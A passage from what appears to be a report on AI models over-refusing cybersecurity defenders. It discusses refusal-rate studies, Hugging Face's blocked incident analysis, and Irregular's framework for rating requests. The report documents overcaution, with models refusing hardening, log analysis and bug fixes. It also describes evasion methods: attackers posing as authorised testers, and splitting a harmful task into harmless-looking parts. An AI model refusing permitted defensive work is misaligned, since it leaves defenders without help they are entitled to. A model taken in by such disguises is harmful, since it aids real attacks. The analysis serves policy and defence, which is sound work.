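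The researchers also listed eleven words that attackers and defenders both use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of these words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted all the requests by whether a listed word appeared instead of comparing matched pairs, so some of the difference may come from the tasks requested rather than the wording.

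The listed words also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed word, and that about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none. Campbell and colleagues tested how well different features of a request predict refusal. Given one refused request and one answered request, a program that looked only for the listed words and claims of authorisation would identify the refused one about 57% of the time. A program using a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning would do so 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to refuse requests because of their general resemblance to harmful ones, and defenders could not avoid most refusals by choosing different words.

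The true refusal rates may be lower, and Campbell and colleagues treat theirs as upper bounds. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% as refusals. The program counted any answer containing a phrase such as "could be misused for" as a refusal, even if the model had answered in full and added a warning. Models probably attach such warnings more often when a request mentions exploits, which would exaggerate the ratio of 2.72.

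All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the safeguards that interrupted hobbyists in October 2026. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often current models refuse defenders. It also does not report whether refusals lowered a team's score.

### Saying that the work is authorised

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned contest, compared with 11.6% of other requests. They refused 50% of requests that contained both such a claim and one of the eleven words, but the published figures imply that there were only about ten of these.

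Campbell and colleagues then removed the claims of authorisation and tried the requests again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the fall amounts to about eleven refusals, and the researchers describe rewriting only the requests that the models had refused. A model can answer the same request differently the second time, so a fair test would also have repeated those requests unchanged.

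In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) adds that the models seemed more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way. The effect was weak, and it disappeared if the defender also claimed authorisation or used one of the listed words.

One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models have learned to associate the claim with attempts to trick them. That suspicion can be reasonable. If attackers send 50 of every 1,000 requests, and 80% of attackers but only 20% of defenders claim authorisation, then the claim appears in 40 requests from attackers and 190 from defenders. Attackers therefore send about 17% of the requests that claim authorisation, compared with 5% of all requests. But a model that refused every request with the claim would turn away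 190 from defenders, and the attackers could stop making it.

A model that trusted the claim would have the opposite problem, because attackers would soon learn to include it. Either way, a rule that depends on what users say about themselves encourages them to change their wording and provides little protection. Campbell wants the surrounding system, rather than the user's prompt, to signal authorisation to the model. The companies' verified access programmes partly do this.

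The problem is worse for an AI agent that defends a network without supervision. Its standing instructions would normally include a statement that it is authorised to analyse attacks, which might make the underlying model more likely to refuse. After a refusal, a person can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an agent may leave the task undone.

### Refusals during a real break-in

In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face needed such help while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. They then switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and finished in hours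 an analysis that they said would usually take days.

Hugging Face later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fable had returned with its stricter classifier eight days before the attack began. Anthropic lists malware analysis as a benign cyber activity, so some of the blocks were probably false alarms.

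In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) writes that the switch delayed the response. Nobody has published how long the delay lasted. Bianco points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and that most organisations could not have changed models so quickly. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to arrange an alternative in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, so a company that waited until an attack to apply could spend that long without a decision.

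Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigation was blocked. The attacker was unrestricted because OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for a test, not because a criminal had chosen an unrestricted model. Hugging Face also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. It saw a separate advantage in running GLM-5.2 itself, because the stolen credentials in the log never left its computers.

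Other security workers have moved to open-weight models for several reasons. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* ("Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), reports complaints that a model may answer a request fully one day and refuse it the next, even for approved users. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped as soon as it detected a security task. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks such restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM.

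Confidentiality also affects how researchers use commercial models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, a company that buys and sells vulnerabilities, told reporters that his colleagues use leading commercial models mainly for reverse engineering. They prefer to find flaws and write exploits on their own computers so that nothing leaks. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have a reason to do this even if commercial models never refused. It is debatable whether helping a company that sells exploits counts as helping defenders. Antipov adds that other researchers do not see the filters as a serious obstacle, because they use AI only for preparatory work.

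In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own service. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to Anthropic's verification process because it required identity documents, a wait of several days and data retention. GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result. This is one angry person's account, but in it the safeguards interrupted a repair after the model had already revealed the flaw.

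### Disguises and divided tasks

Attackers can describe themselves as defenders, which gives AI companies a strong reply to these complaints. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that people could easily convince an agent it was carrying out legitimate security tests.

Attackers can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and notes that requests that each contribute little to an attack can together supply its decisive parts. A company that judged each request separately and gave users the benefit of the doubt could therefore end up helping with a whole attack.

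Jones and colleagues, at the security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, found that newer models refuse some tasks they should help with and help with some they should refuse. They tested eight models on web security tasks involving government, healthcare, power and transport. In one test, simple dummy pages appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%. In a more realistic test, which placed vulnerable pages within real organisations' websites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and both Claude models never refused.

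The researchers wanted an agent to find out what a target was before deciding whether to help. In the realistic test, the models both checked the target and refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. They were also too willing to help where a mistake could do the most damage, so loosening every safeguard would be a poor way to reduce the refusals that Scale counted.

Jones and colleagues propose judging requests by their target. A model would always refuse security testing in their four sensitive fields, always help with obvious practice systems, and decide everything else from context. They admit that most work falls in the last group. Their proposal covers websites and would be harder to apply to reverse engineering, where the target is often a file on the user's own computer. Refusing everything connected with transport could also have stopped the researchers who got the Polish trains running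 again.

Companies are beginning to measure both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The index is not specific to cybersecurity, but a similar one for security tasks would stop a developer from improving its score by refusing everything.

### Irregular's five parameters

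Linder and most of her colleagues work at Irregular, the company that tested GPT-6 Astra on real products. Their framework rates what a full answer would do, regardless of the user's stated purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the work.

| Parameter | What it measures | Ratings, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack a full answer would carry out | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
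| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm, including how far it could spread and how easily victims could detect and reverse it | Negligible or none, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much cybersecurity expertise the answer demonstrates, regardless of what the user knows | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
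| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people would make a similar request | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

Linder and colleagues illustrate the first parameter with a series of requests about one program. Checking its code for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution, and writing exploits for them as well makes a meaningful one. If the model then finds exposed systems and attacks them, it has carried out nearly the whole attack. The user may give the same reason for every request, but the model does more of the attacker's work with each one.

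Security specialists developed the parameters by writing sample requests and rating them. They then searched for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and added parameters to separate them. Under the framework, each company would decide which ratings should lead to a refusal, and could accept more risk when an answer offers more benefit to defenders.

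This approach would probably have avoided some of the refusals described above. Linder and colleagues rate a broad request to harden an organisation's systems as essential to defence, whereas the models in Scale's study refused hardening requests more often than any other kind. Linder and colleagues also rate searching a network log for signs of a break-in as a significant benefit to defence. Hugging Face's request was similar, and summarising a past attack would have contributed almost nothing to a new one.

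Ignoring stated purpose altogether seems excessive, though. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* reports that three leading models refused a request with an openly malicious introduction but complied with the same request without it. Linder and colleagues consider this inconsistent because the requested actions were identical. But a company could reasonably act on an admission of malicious intent, which few honest people would make, even if it disregards claims to be a defender because anyone can make them. It is more worrying that the models complied at all, since the task involved collecting passwords and deleting the records that would reveal it.

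The framework also doesn't directly measure what attackers can already get elsewhere. Its rating for technical complexity partly makes up for this, because an answer that any beginner could produce adds little. But a complex exploit is still complex after somebody publishes it, even though a model that then reproduces it adds almost no harm. The marginal-risk formula accounts for this change, so a company would need to use it alongside the five ratings.

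### Four requests

The framework can be tried on four kinds of low-level work:

- Someone wants a driver for a Wi-Fi chip whose maker has published no documentation.
- The owner of a smart-home device wants a program to replace the cloud service that its maker has shut down.
- The owner of a router wants the model to check a copy of its firmware for security flaws.
- Someone wants a working exploit that takes control of a router model in wide use, for a flaw with no patch or public exploit.

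The scores and suggested responses below are this report's own, and a security specialist might reasonably change several of them. They are based on Irregular's definitions, but Irregular did not rate these requests.

| | Chip driver | Cloud replacement | Firmware check | Router exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Minimal | Minimal | Meaningful |
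| Offensive risk | Negligible | Low | Medium | High |
| Technical complexity | Non-expert | Practitioner | Expert | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Moderate | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon | Occasional | Quite uncommon |
| Suggested response | Help | Help | Help find and fix flaws, but treat a request for an exploit separately | Refuse the general public and consider verified testers |

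The driver gets the lowest rating for complexity because Irregular measures only cybersecurity expertise. Writing a driver can be very difficult, but that difficulty is a poor measure of danger. The driver also offers no particular security benefit, so Linder and colleagues' strictest sample policy, which they describe as overly restrictive, would not allow it. That policy allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate defensive benefit. Under a sensible policy, a model would first check whether an answer contributes anything to an attack, and help if it does not.

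Rarity is a poor sign of possible misuse in this kind of work. Linder and colleagues treat it as a weak signal, but legitimate requests can also be rare, since few people ever need a driver for a particular obscure chip. The driver and the exploit have the same frequency rating but differ in how much they contribute to an attack and how much harm could follow. Frequency is more useful for estimating how many honest people a refusal would inconvenience.

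The cloud replacement scores slightly higher for risk because a description of how the device communicates could help someone who can already interfere with its connection. The replacement could also improve the owner's security by keeping data at home. The low risk rating assumes the maker's servers are gone. While they are running, work on the same protocol could expose other people's devices, as Sammy Azdoufal discovered with his vacuum.

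The firmware check is the hardest to judge. Under Irregular's approach, the user's claim to own the router does not affect the score. The same firmware may run in thousands of other homes, so a flaw could be valuable to an attacker. But the owner could switch off a vulnerable feature or report the flaw, and the maker could then protect all users. These benefits justify helping, although Anthropic's rule would send the request to an older model because the firmware is a binary. If the user then asks for an exploit, the model's contribution rises from minimal to meaningful, and the company should decide again whether to help.

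The router exploit rates as meaningful rather than nearly complete because its user must still find vulnerable routers and attack them. The exploit has some value to the router's maker and to hired testers, who may need to prove that a flaw is serious, but they can get that help through verified access. A member of the public who wants to protect one router usually needs a patch or a safer setting instead.

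An attacker could start with the firmware check and request the rest in small pieces, so a company also has to consider what the answers provide together. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating requests one at a time cannot solve this problem. Closer monitoring would also raise false alarms. An incident responder may submit thousands of attack commands in an afternoon, so counting suspicious requests would make that person look worse than a patient attacker. Looking at what the answers are producing would be more useful, since an investigator ends up with an account of a past break-in, while an attacker ends up with a program that can cause a new one.
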